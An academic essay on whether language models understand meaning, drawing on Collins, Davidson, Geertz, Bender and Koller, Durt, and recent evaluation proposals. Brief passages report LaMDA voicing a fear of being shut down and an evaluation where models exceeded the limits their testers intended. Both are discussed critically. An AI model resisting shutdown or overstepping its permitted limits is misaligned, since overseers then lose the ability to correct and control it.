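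Collins could reply with an argument that is mostly in the paper already. Collins and Thorne describe some sciences as "hypernormal", meaning that researchers agree so completely on procedures and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, where they see no reason why machines should not contribute, just as machines win at games with fixed rules. Mathematics would seem to qualify if any subject does. Wittgenstein remarked that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. There is no program that checks whether a greeting is correct, but where everyone agrees on what counts as a correct step, a program can check each step, and a model can practise against it without asking anyone's opinion.

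This reply is partly convincing. Settled standards help explain why AI advanced so fast in mathematics, and success there is poor evidence that a model can tell when a gift is late. But Collins and Thorne also say that work in a hypernormal science is limited only by time and resources and does not need creativity, which is a strange description of improving on a method from 1969. FunSearch needed a great deal of trial and error, which partly fits what they say. But there are far too many sets of points in eight dimensions to try them all, so the model had to produce programs worth testing. Finding a solution takes more than agreement on what counts as one, and knowing how to find it is at least part of what people mean by original thought.

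The term "hypernormal" also risks coming to mean whatever machines turn out to be good at. Collins and Thorne could avoid this by naming in advance the fields in which they expect models to keep failing. Their own account suggests a test case in gravitational-wave physics. Physicists in this field regularly receive new papers, some sound and some by cranks, and hardly anyone writes about them for the first few weeks. A researcher could hide the author and journal names, ask models and physicists which papers deserve a closer reading, and compare their answers before discussion of the papers reaches the internet.

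## The case that outsiders can reconstruct understanding

MacIntyre's argument that nobody can call the Azande mistaken without first translating what they say applies well beyond witchcraft. An outsider who finds a people's beliefs strange must already understand many of their sentences. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) built a theory around this idea. He asked how somebody could come to understand a language from scratch, using only what an observer can see and hear. He concluded that it makes no sense to speak of a way of thinking that is completely closed to outsiders.

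### Cold soup and a handsome yawl

The interpreter in Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) has no dictionary or bilingual friend, and she doesn't know what the speakers believe or want. But she can notice that a speaker holds a sentence true at a given moment before she knows what the sentence means, for instance because he nods when somebody utters it. Davidson's example is Kurt, who holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him. If other German speakers also accept the sentence when it is raining near them and reject it when it is dry, she has evidence that "Es regnet" is true, when somebody says it, if and only if it is raining near that person at the time.

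An outsider learning a language can't interpret it one sentence at a time, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited, so she looks for parts that recur. Suppose people in a riverside village accept "tamo sil" when the river is cold, "veda sil" when the soup is cold and "veda ruk" when the soup is warm. She guesses that "tamo" means "river", "veda" "soup", "sil" "cold" and "ruk" "warm", and predicts that people will reject "tamo ruk" until the river warms in late summer. If they do, she can interpret a sentence she had never heard anyone use.

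Davidson wanted a theory that would let an interpreter derive the conditions under which any sentence is true from a limited stock of words and ways of combining them. He took the theory's form from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had defined truth by taking translation for granted. Davidson reversed this approach, taking truth for granted in order to explain meaning. His interpreter starts with logic, looking for words that behave like "not" and "and". She then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept or reject as their surroundings change. Sentences about witches come last, because nothing she can see settles them and she has to interpret them through words she has already worked out.

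A man nods at "veda sil" over a bowl of steaming soup. Perhaps "sil" does not mean cold, or perhaps he hasn't noticed the steam. His nod depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right, by her own standards, about things like the soup in front of them, and works out meanings on that assumption. She can later allow for mistakes she can explain. But she needs to start from this assumption because if the villagers could be wrong about everything, "veda sil" could mean anything, and no nod would support one reading over another.

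People do the same in their own language. In another of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably saw the mast's position correctly and uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

Charity can lead an interpreter to make foreigners sound too much like herself. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that she should credit speakers with the beliefs, including false ones, that would be understandable in their circumstances. This works better for the poison oracle, since an interpreter who insisted on making the Azande right by European standards would never translate any of their words as "witch". Davidson also accepted that more than one finished theory might fit all the evidence, and compared choosing between them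 to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

### A language nobody else could enter

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson examined the claim that some peoples think in ways that outsiders cannot understand. He assumed that people whose languages can be translated into each other share a scheme of concepts. A scheme wholly closed to outsiders would then be a language that no outsider could translate any part of, and it is unclear what would make it a language rather than noise.

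Someone might say that a conceptual scheme closed to outsiders organises the world for its speakers. Davidson replied that nobody can organise a wardrobe without arranging the shirts and shoes in it. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in the world, and an outsider could identify at least some of them. Someone might instead say that the scheme fits the facts. A sentence fits the facts if and only if it is true, so the closed scheme would be a large body of true sentences that nobody else can translate. Davidson thought that we cannot make sense of this idea. We understand what it is for "Schnee ist weiss" to be true in German because we can say that it is true if and only if snow is white, and saying so uses a translation. Schemes can differ in smaller ways, but an outsider can detect these differences only against a background of sentences that she understands.

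Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that people less capable than we are could use Davidson's argument to reach a false conclusion. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not translate general relativity, and one of them might use the argument to conclude that there was nothing to translate. A defender can fairly answer that these people would still understand physicists who asked for the salt. But this answer shows only that no language can be entirely closed to outsiders, and parts of it may still be beyond some of them. That is enough to answer anyone who thinks outsiders cannot understand a form of life at all, but it does not answer Collins's claim that outsiders miss the collective tacit knowledge of a particular group.

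### What a man is called

Anthropologists do something similar to what Davidson's imaginary interpreter does. Bronislaw Malinowski's private diary, published after his death, discredited the once-common belief that they succeeded through an unusual gift for feeling as the natives feel. Malinowski had done more than anybody to spread that belief, but in the diary he was rude about the people he lived with and often wished he were somewhere else. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, took the diary as a reason to ask how ethnographers understand people if not by empathy.

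Geertz's answer was that they study the words, images, institutions and behaviour with which people present themselves to one another. In the Moroccan town of Sefrou, he studied the *nisba*, a form that turns the name of a place, tribe or trade into a name for a person. One man worked in Fez, where his colleagues called him a Sefroui. In Sefrou, people from outside his tribe, the Beni Yazgha, called him a Yazghi. Fellow tribesmen used the name of his section of the tribe, and people from that section used a narrower name still. In Egypt, people would have called him a Maghrebi, a North African. Everyone knew a man's *nisba*, even people who knew nothing of his character or wealth. Geertz concluded that in Sefrou a person's public identity is a position relative to whoever is speaking and leaves almost everything else about him open.

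To learn how Moroccans use names such as "Yazghi", an observer needs to record who calls whom what, and where, but does not need to be Moroccan or feel what it is like to be a Yazghi. Geertz thought that being Moroccan might even get in the way, because people use such concepts without noticing that they are concepts. He claimed to perceive the concepts his informants used to perceive things, but not what they perceived. He compared this kind of understanding to seeing a joke or catching an allusion.

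One passage in Geertz fits badly with his thesis that an outsider can understand people by reading their public symbols. In Java, he met a young man whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a fixed smile and formal apologies for her absence, and tried to flatten his feelings through mystical exercises. Geertz writes that only someone who has seen such a thing can take the Javanese idea of the self seriously. If so, reading public symbols was not quite enough even for him. But many of his readers have taken the idea seriously with only his few sentences about the widower as evidence.

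### The sociologist who answered as a physicist

Unlike Geertz, who never claimed that he could pass for a Moroccan, Collins has claimed that he could more or less pass for a physicist, and he tested the claim. He defines interactional expertise as fluency in the language of a practice, acquired by talking with practitioners, without the ability to carry out the practice. Collins could discuss gravitational-wave detectors with physicists, but he could not do the calculations or help build a detector.

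Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports a test in which a gravitational wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, with the names removed, and tried to say which came from Collins. Seven could not tell, and two took Collins for the physicist. Some of the rules made the test easier to pass. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, mention that the organisers banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate, and edited out obvious marks of style. The result therefore covers only what physicists can say without mathematics, which leaves out a good deal of physics.

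In 2015 Collins took a harder test with eight new questions. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32 without knowing who had written them. Three other physicists in their field averaged 27, and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17. Two social scientists who did not know his work then marked the same answers and did not distinguish the experts from the others, giving every group between 17 and 20.

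Collins and Evans also ran games with larger groups. They reasoned that colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, while people with normal colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss theirs. If talk alone can teach a practice, then colour-blind people should be good at pretending to see colours, and people who see colours should be bad at pretending to be colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could not tell people who were well socialised in the relevant talk from people with the full practical experience, but could identify people who were not well socialised in it. Without the comparison in both directions, the colour-blind players might have passed simply because pretending is easy. A review of a book by Collins and Evans in American Scientist (2008) objected that it is strange to call ordinary colour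 vision an expertise. The label is strange, but the experiment requires only an experience that some people have and others just hear about.

The contrast was larger for blindness. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, define the pass rate as 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses. It is 100% if the judges do no better than chance and 0% if they are always right. Blind people who pretended to be sighted scored 86%, and sighted people who pretended to be blind scored 13%. If no judge was undecided, the judges guessed right 57% of the time when blind people were pretending and more than 93% of the time when sighted people were. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out that some people took several roles in the blindness study but the analysis treated their data as independent, so the figures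 are less certain than they look. In their own study, Arsal and colleagues instead had blind and sighted people describe how they cross a street, and they too found evidence that people pick up such knowledge by immersion.

Collins and Evans used imitation games to test their bold conjecture that someone who has learned only through talk can, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test of language alone. They admit they did not really believe it and chose blindness as a test case to find where it failed. They have since said that the conjecture needs modifying for some conditions that affect the brain early in life.

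All this is awkward for Collins as a critic of machines. He had already taken sides against Dreyfus over Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as severely disabled from birth yet completely fluent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case to argue that a mind can learn language without an ordinary human body. Dreyfus's side replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back. Collins thought she needed very little of one, because she could make up for the rest by talking with other people. He wrote that a lion cub able to converse could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs, although its legs would never fit one. A society of lions would have no chairs to talk about, but the cub would learn its language from a society that did. A language model is in much the same position as the cub, and it has been trained on more human language than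 anyone could hear in a lifetime.

Collins replies that immersion means taking part in live talk. Reading a clear account of a science, he warns, makes people feel they understand it when they don't. His example is an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already cut noise to the level required, so the extra length of the 4-kilometre detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins stops the story there and challenges his readers to say how he should answer. He had asked Barish whether the prototype used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement might add noise, though he thought it would be the boring kind. Collins thinks that readers who can't find such a reply have less interactional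 expertise than he has, however well they followed his book.

He also reports that his expertise faded when he saw less of the physicists. In the 2015 test he marked their answers about underground detectors as wrong, because he still believed the main point of going underground was to escape changes in air density caused by wind. The physicists had come to think tiny seismic ripples in the ground were a bigger problem. This is weaker evidence for the importance of live talk than Collins supposes, since he documents the change with a 2011 review article, and a reader who kept up with the journals would have known about it. Another loss is harder to make up for by reading. Of the 45 people whose emails he kept from two days of discussion after the first detection, he roughly knew only 20, and he could not tell how seriously to take what the others wrote.

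In *Cultural Competence in Context*, the sociologists Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tried the same kind of game with a language model, having Finnish judges question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it had presumably learned from far less Finnish than English. After three or more questions each, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial wording did worse than chance, because the model was good at it. With only 36 judges, the result is also compatible with people being somewhat better than chance. Earlier studies had found that even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns, but those judges were trying to tell them from majority Finns, not a model from a person.

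Passing as a person in general may also be easier than passing as a practitioner. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test with rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but talked unconvincingly about fear and the discipline of training. Results also depend on the instructions a model is given. *Who are you?* (2026) cites games in English in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had a persona to play, while the figure for GPT-4, an older model, was 49.7% with its best instructions. Collins can still object that these conversations are short and that few of the questions probe a specialist community. But he can hardly dismiss the method, because in 1990 he recommended such tests for judging how well a machine fits into human interaction.

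### Condolences and congratulations

If models can learn so much of a practice from text, the text must contain it in some form. The linguist Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea that Schüle places behind the way networks represent words. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is a simple measure of the pattern:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

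Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. If the words occur independently, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if they occur together more often than they would independently, and negative if they occur together less often.

Imagine 1,000 private letters. "Condolences" occurs in 40 of them, "funeral" in 100, and both in 32. By chance one would expect both in 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 4 letters. The fraction is therefore 0.032 / 0.004 = 8, and with logarithms to base 2 the PMI is 3. "Dear" occurs in 900 letters, including 36 of the 40 with "condolences". That is a larger overlap than "funeral" has, but it is exactly what chance predicts, so the PMI is 0. Further invented counts might give this table:

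| | funeral | wedding | dear |
|---|---|---|---|
| condolences | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| sympathy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| congratulations | −2 | 3 | 0 |

The rows for "condolences" and "sympathy" are similar, even though writers may seldom use both words in the same letter, since either will do. The cosine, a standard measure of whether two rows point the same way, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.99 for "condolences" and "sympathy" and −0.92 for "condolences" and "congratulations". Someone who knew no English could learn from the table that the first two words are used similarly and that the third belongs to a different occasion. The counts reflect part of a custom, although no letter states the rule.

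The table is too crude to distinguish a tactless letter containing both "congratulations" and "funeral" from one that reports a grandmother's funeral and then a cousin's engagement. Language models do better because they take account of word order and the whole passage. Schüle explains that they can't memorise every sequence, because a table of every ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would have 10^50 entries. A network therefore has to use what it learned about one word when it meets a similar one. Networks are still related to counting methods. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, a popular early method for training word representations, in effect compresses a table of PMI values shifted by a constant.

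Some of this structure matches things the model has never perceived. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models represent colour words with a standard map of how people see colours. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In some respects, the models were like the colour-blind players, who had learned about colours by listening to people who see them.

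### A hundred sentences or twenty words

A critic may say that a model has only learned to produce the right outputs, as a parrot might. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a way to make this complaint precise. He imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. The two may respond identically to every sentence, but the processes behind their responses differ. If the second speaker forgets what a name means, she no longer understands any of the ten sentences that contain it, while the first can forget one of those sentences and still understand the other nine.

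Martin Davies developed this into a definition of tacit knowledge in 1990, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. The definition sets three constraints. Semantic description requires the meanings of the system's inputs and outputs to follow a pattern, such as all sentences with the same name being about the same person. Causal systematicity requires a single mechanism to produce all the cases that fall under the pattern. Syntactic structure requires the inputs to share some feature that triggers this mechanism. Davies denied that neural networks could meet these constraints, but Budding argues that certain features of language models' architecture do meet them.

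Researchers can look for this. If a model has tacit knowledge of whom people console, changing one internal mechanism should alter its behaviour across funerals, redundancies and lost dogs, not just in one sentence about a funeral. Such a result would distinguish the model from the "clever simulations" that Geertz complained of in descriptions of culture. But Davies defines tacit knowledge by how a system is built inside, while Collins uses the term for knowledge that a group holds and renews. A model could fully meet Davies's definition even if its knowledge were ten years behind that of the physicists.

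### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the marks and sounds of a language its form, and they define meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, the octopus can manage only vague praise. When she asks for help against an angry bear and has only some sticks, it has nothing useful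 to send. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form could not give useful advice about bears has not held up. GPT-2 gave useless answers when they tried the question on it, but current models answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that the octopus in their thought experiment had only overheard two people chatting, while the models were trained on wilderness manuals. But this reply attributes the octopus's failure to how little it had heard, and an argument from form alone was supposed to hold for any amount of text.

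The argument can also go wrong by treating text as bare marks. People write that two things are the same, or that a claim turned out false, and this gives a learner some evidence about meaning. William Merrill and colleagues studied an idealised case in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Their learner can ask whether two expressions are equal in a given context, and must work out which expressions mean the same. It can succeed if every expression keeps its meaning in all contexts, but no such learner can succeed in some languages where meaning depends on context. Meaning in human languages often depends on context. However, the proof only rules out guaranteed success in the worst case, and people have no such guarantee when they learn a language.

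Davidson's account of radical interpretation gives only limited support to the claim that the octopus could learn what the sentences mean. His interpreter could see the rain when Kurt accepted "Es regnet". The octopus receives the sentence without the weather, so it cannot take even the first step of radical interpretation. In later essays, such as *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson argued that speakers must share a world with others to mean anything at all. When a child says "table", she could be responding to the table, to the light reaching her eyes, or to something further back in the chain of causes. Davidson thought that nothing about the child alone could settle which. On his account, which he called triangulation, she is responding to the table because her teacher also responds to it and each of them responds to the other's reaction. In a 1990 essay on the Turing test, he accepted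 that a judge must rely on what is observable from outside, but objected that the test hides too much of it, because typed answers don't show how the machine's words are connected with things.

One reply is that models inherit these connections. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano have never met him or anyone who did, and they refer to him because they got the name from others who used it for him. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words might refer in the same way. If that is right, the people who wrote the texts did the triangulating long ago. Davidson would probably answer that people who pass on a name have triangulated over other things, such as tables, while a model trained on text has never triangulated over anything.

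Another reply is that a model may need very little contact with the world, because text has already fixed how words relate to one another. For example, a model can learn from text that most people write with the right hand and that someone facing north has east on the right, yet still be unable to tell which side is left and which is right. One labelled picture would be enough to connect both words to the sides they name. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a similar idea in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave text-trained models a few examples of how words for directions or colours apply in a simple world written out in symbols. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could then apply related words that had not been in the examples.

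Many current models also learn from images. A photograph of steaming soup with the caption "hot soup" supplies what Davidson's interpreter started with, a sentence and the circumstances in which somebody accepted it. It leaves out the exchange between teacher and child, because the photographer never finds out how the model interpreted the picture. Machines that act come closer to that exchange. If a kitchen robot brings the hot soup and its owner says "No, the cold one", both have responded to the same bowl, and the robot can respond to the correction. Davidson would have required more, since he thought that a creature has beliefs only if it grasps the difference between being wrong and merely getting an unwelcome reaction. But he gave no reason why a machine could not learn to grasp this difference, and on his view an observer would look for the evidence in what the robot did next.

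## The view that models hold patterns which people make sense of

Some philosophers think a machine can handle words extremely well without understanding any of them. On this view, people's understanding has shaped their use of words so thoroughly that a model of the use alone can produce sensible text, and readers supply the rest of the meaning. The fullest version is in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, who work in phenomenology, cognitive science and psychiatry.

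### An answer about the pandemic

Froese and others surveyed people about their experiences of the Covid pandemic, and asked whether they had had any kind of experience that seemed strange or unfamiliar. Durt and colleagues put this question to GPT-3, an early language model, which produced a first-person answer about feeling more anxious in general, having more intrusive thoughts about the virus, and never having experienced anything like it before. Durt and colleagues print the answer as a typical response and remark that we can easily identify with the participant, before revealing that GPT-3 wrote it.

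This works better as a demonstration than as a test. They print a single answer and don't report how many they collected, or whether anyone tried to tell the model's answers from people's. But readers can try the demonstration on themselves. The answer contains no details of anyone's life, such as a closed school or a father in hospital. Readers who lived through 2020 can supply such details from memory, so the answer seems to come from someone who was there too.

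### An old premise that now points the other way

Critics such as Dreyfus argued that machines would use language badly because using it well requires understanding, which machines lack. While machines did use language badly, few people had reason to question whether using it well requires understanding. Now that machines write fluently, that premise implies that they understand. Durt and colleagues concede that practical advances have made at least some of the old arguments obsolete, and that language models seem to know, in a pragmatic sense, which facts are relevant in many situations. They still hold that machines do not understand, but they give up the claim that using language well requires understanding.

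Other critics' arguments never depended on machines failing. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for handling Chinese symbols, and so gives fluent answers without understanding them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that retells this story, describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. Durt and colleagues are not satisfied with Searle's argument either, or with Bender and Koller's later one. They argue that if a model works only on the form of language, its ability to put words together in new and relevant ways still needs explaining, and that insisting this is not real understanding doesn't explain it.

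Durt and colleagues' argument does not depend on models failing, so better models do not weaken it. But they also can't cite models' mistakes as proof, so their case depends on how well they explain models' successes.

### The glove and the collage

Durt and colleagues start their explanation with how people talk and write. Someone who begins a letter to a widow with "I was so sorry to hear" has usually not planned the whole sentence. The opening words limit what can follow, and the next words come to her without a search. Durt and colleagues compare the words to iron filings that arrange themselves in a magnetic field, and the whole process to making a collage. The writer works without an outline, adding phrases that others have used before, such as "he always had time for" and "if there is anything I can do". Each phrase affects what can go next to it, and the finished letter may still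 be unlike any other.

Following the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, Durt and colleagues distinguish a language as a system from what particular people say on particular occasions. Speech forms the system, which then guides speech. The usual phrases of condolence suit grief because generations of people have written them to the bereaved. A model that learns how the phrases go together has therefore learned something about consolation, but only the part that people write down, and most languages have no written form. Durt and colleagues accept Wittgenstein's remark that we can often explain a word's meaning by its use. They add that use includes what people are doing when they talk, and that text reflects this incompletely and with distortions.

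On this account, a language model also makes collages, but by statistics alone. It is like an empty glove moved by electronics, and people who see the fingers bend assume there is a hand inside. When someone asked LaMDA, a Google model, what it was afraid of, it replied that it had never said this out loud before, but that "there's a very deep fear of being shut down". A Google engineer came to believe that the model had feelings. Durt and colleagues point out that a computer afraid of being switched off is a cliché, familiar from HAL in the film *2001*. The confessional opening hides the cliché, because a person who talks like that is either deeply moved or lying. They add that much human talk is just as mindless, which makes a machine's clichés harder to notice.

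The comparison with a collage explains clichés better than it explains new results. Every English sentence consists of old words and every new proof of old symbols, so it is unsurprising that a model's output consists of old pieces. It is harder to explain how the model picks pieces that fit. The answer "by statistics" names a method but doesn't explain why it works so well. FunSearch's programs for the cap set problem were presumably collages of familiar code, but one of them produced a larger set than anyone had found before, and the size of that set does not depend on how readers interpret it.

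### Context and co-text

Durt's later *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes two things that writers on AI both call context. Co-text is the text around a word. Context in the broad sense also includes the world in which people use the word: who is speaking, what they are doing, and what everyone present takes for granted. A language model has only the co-text. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm. Sometimes the surrounding sentences show which it is, but sometimes only people who saw the speaker roll her eyes can tell.

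The computer scientist Christopher Manning argued that co-text, the text surrounding a word, is enough to give it some meaning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai can learn that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, and the word then means something to her. Manning concluded that language models learn meanings too. Durt replies that the definition helps her only because she already knows something about India and about playing music. If every word in the definition were as strange to her as "shehnai", she would learn nothing. A child who learns the word "cat" from one example likewise already knows the furry animal.

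Durt thinks that adding sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, because they would only give the model more co-text, meaning data that relates to other data. When the kitchen robot's owner says "No, the cold one", the robot would receive one more string of words and some numbers from its camera. But the same argument would apply to people, because their eyes also send the brain only signals, which the brain relates to other signals. Durt could answer that the whole person, not the brain, sees the soup, and that soup matters to a creature that gets hungry. But then what the robot lacks is hunger, and the distinction between context and co-text adds nothing to the argument.

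Durt more usefully suggests asking how far co-text can compensate for missing context, rather than whether models understand context. He thinks it can compensate remarkably well, and that readers filling the gaps explains only part of this. He rejects the description of models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat fragments of text, because their new combinations of words follow relations of meaning that come from human use.

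His question could be tested, though he does not propose a test himself. An evaluator could collect ambiguous remarks from real conversations and give a model first each remark alone, then the rest of the conversation, then a description of the people and the room. At each stage, the evaluator would compare the model's interpretation with that of the people who were there. If the model was already right before it got the description, the co-text was enough.

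### Testing people and models together

If people supply part of the meaning of a model's output, testing only the model leaves out their contribution. Several recent papers propose studying the people too, though they differ on what to measure.

Fenoglio gives the human side the most weight. He calls communication between people and models asymmetric because only the human recipient decides whether an output is correct, only humans are accountable for it, and it has standing in a conversation only if a human takes it up. An output that somebody reads and rejects still counts as a rejected move, but one that nobody reads has no standing. Fenoglio draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that the recipient completes a communication and the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to. Because a model is committed to nothing, he regards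 its false statements as cases where readers expected a reliability that its way of producing text does not guarantee, rather than as the model's own mistakes. If a lawyer files a brief with a precedent that a model made up, the court will hold the lawyer responsible.

No test of a model bears on these conditions, so an evaluator who accepted them would study the users. Fenoglio's example is programming by describing what one wants and letting a model write the code. With the same model, an experienced developer gets code that others can maintain, while a novice gets code that looks right but fails under inspection. Fenoglio reports no measurements, but a researcher could give one model to users with different levels of experience and compare the results. He calls human competence the decisive variable. Unlike the three conditions, this claim could turn out to be false. If better models narrowed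 the gap between experts and novices, the user's competence would matter less.

Kommers and colleagues (2026) give the machine a larger role. They describe generative AI as a cultural technology because its makers build it from a culture's products and it then affects what that culture produces. They also call such systems "context machines" because each one computes, at every step, what should come next given what is already there. They say that the systems "do" interpretation, though not in the way humans do.

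They object to tests that ask a question once and compare the answer with a fixed key, and they want three changes:

- Tests should run over several exchanges. They cite work suggesting that a model's behaviour comes to seem social, for instance as if it were building a relationship, only after several turns.
- Tests should include people and assess what a person and a model produce together.
- Tests should measure whether a response is appropriate in a particular cultural setting. One benchmark they mention contrasts Chinese and American viewers' norms for AI-generated videos.

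These are sensible tests whether or not models interpret anything. The argument that models do interpret relies on loose resemblances. Kommers and colleagues count the fact that several next words may be legitimate as a kind of plurality. But a model that gives "mat" a probability of 40% and "sofa" 20% has two ways to continue a sentence, not two interpretations of a finished one. Likewise, the "context" in "context machine" is mostly what Durt calls co-text.

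The 2025 paper by Kommers and colleagues proposes using models to help write thick descriptions of far more material than scholars could read. The proposal builds on qualitative coding, a routine method in social science. A researcher who studies distress on social media might write a paragraph on how enraged people use punctuation, and assistants would then score each post from 0 to 3. Under the proposal, a model would both write the paragraph and score the posts, whatever the subject. Professional coders would score a sample of the same posts, and the check would measure how well the model agrees with them.

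This fits badly with another of the paper's principles, that meaning has no single source of truth. The one-word reply "Fine." with a full stop may express fury in one family and just be tidy punctuation in another. Coders who belong to neither family could agree with the model and with one another and still be wrong about one of the families. Kommers and colleagues say that lived experience must count alongside expert distance, so an evaluator should also ask the people who wrote the posts. They also admit that the scheme might measure something narrow that passes for something deeper, or that it might work and a government could then use it to monitor what people think.

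Behrooz Razeghi, a computer scientist, would evaluate the whole exchange between a person and a model. In *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, he treats a model's output as a candidate reading, which a person then questions, revises and takes responsibility for. He reports no experiments, but his list of things to assess is the most detailed of any of these proposals. An evaluator would go through the record of an exchange and check:

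- whether the reading is faithful to individual passages and to the text as a whole;
- whether the model pointed out ambiguities;
- whether it offered other defensible readings;
- whether each claim leads back to a source or carries a label as uncertain;
- whether a round of criticism and revision removed errors;
- whether the user could contest and change the result, and did.

Razeghi also wants each system to display an "artificial horizon", a written statement of the sources, assumptions and values it works from. A legal assistant might be described as covering American federal appeal cases after a certain date and interpreting statutes by their wording. The user could then switch to another approach and see how the answer changes. This would reveal some of a system's prejudgments, but only those its designers know about. Gadamer worried most about the ones nobody has noticed. For example,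 users would not have learned from a statement of sources that a model tends to put Western food into Arabic sentences.

Software could run most of the checks on Razeghi's list, and a second model might do much of the criticism. The person remains essential because Razeghi reserves the word "understanding" for people with a place in history and requires a human to approve important decisions. This rule is reasonable for a court or a hospital, but it does not explain how a model manages without a person.

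### Work that nobody reads

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can issue commands, receive the results and choose its next step. METR (2026), an organisation that tests agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long the same tasks take people. By its estimate, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a roughly thousandfold increase. The figures for the longest tasks are rough, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, but such errors could hardly account for an increase that large.

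Suppose an AI agent is investigating why a shop's website charges some customers twice. It reads the code and writes itself a note that the site retries payments before the bank has confirmed the first attempt. It then writes a test that reproduces the fault, fixes the code and reruns the test. The double charges stop, and the shop's owner never reads the note. The agent takes the right steps because of the note's content, and a note about currency conversion would have sent it to the wrong file. But if people supply the sense of what a model writes, the note had no sense, because no person read it.

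Fenoglio's answer to cases like this is that people set the agent's goal, permissions and stopping conditions, so its work is delegated human action, and taking people out of one step only postpones interpretation to a later one. He says the same of a recent evaluation in which models went beyond the limits their testers had intended, since the models were using a route nobody foresaw to pursue a goal that people had given them. He allows that messages no human ever reads may have effects, but says they do not count as communication. He may well be right about who is responsible, but none of this explains why the repair worked, because the owner's interpretation at the end cannot have guided the agent to the right file several hours earlier.

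Another option is to deny that meaning depends on a reader. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that an utterance's meaning does not depend on the speaker's intentions in the way philosophers usually assume, even when the speaker is human. A chatbot's words can then be meaningful without a mind behind them, and without anyone counting the chatbot as a member of the linguistic community. On this view, the agent's note presumably means what the same English sentence would mean anywhere. But a note can be meaningful even if no one uses it, and the agent also went on to act on its note correctly.

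The best reply for Durt and colleagues is that the human contribution comes at the beginning of the process rather than the end. Programmers designed the language of the website's code, wrote error messages to tell one another what had gone wrong, and left a large written record of similar faults. They had made sense of double payments long before the agent started. The agent follows the patterns they left, which lead to the right file because the programmers knew what they were doing. This reply is consistent with Durt's view that readers who fill the gaps are only part of the explanation.

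The reply also suggests that agents will do well on long tasks if people have written down most of what matters and something like a test shows whether each step worked. They should do worse at settling two neighbours' quarrel over a hedge if it is really about something neither has mentioned.

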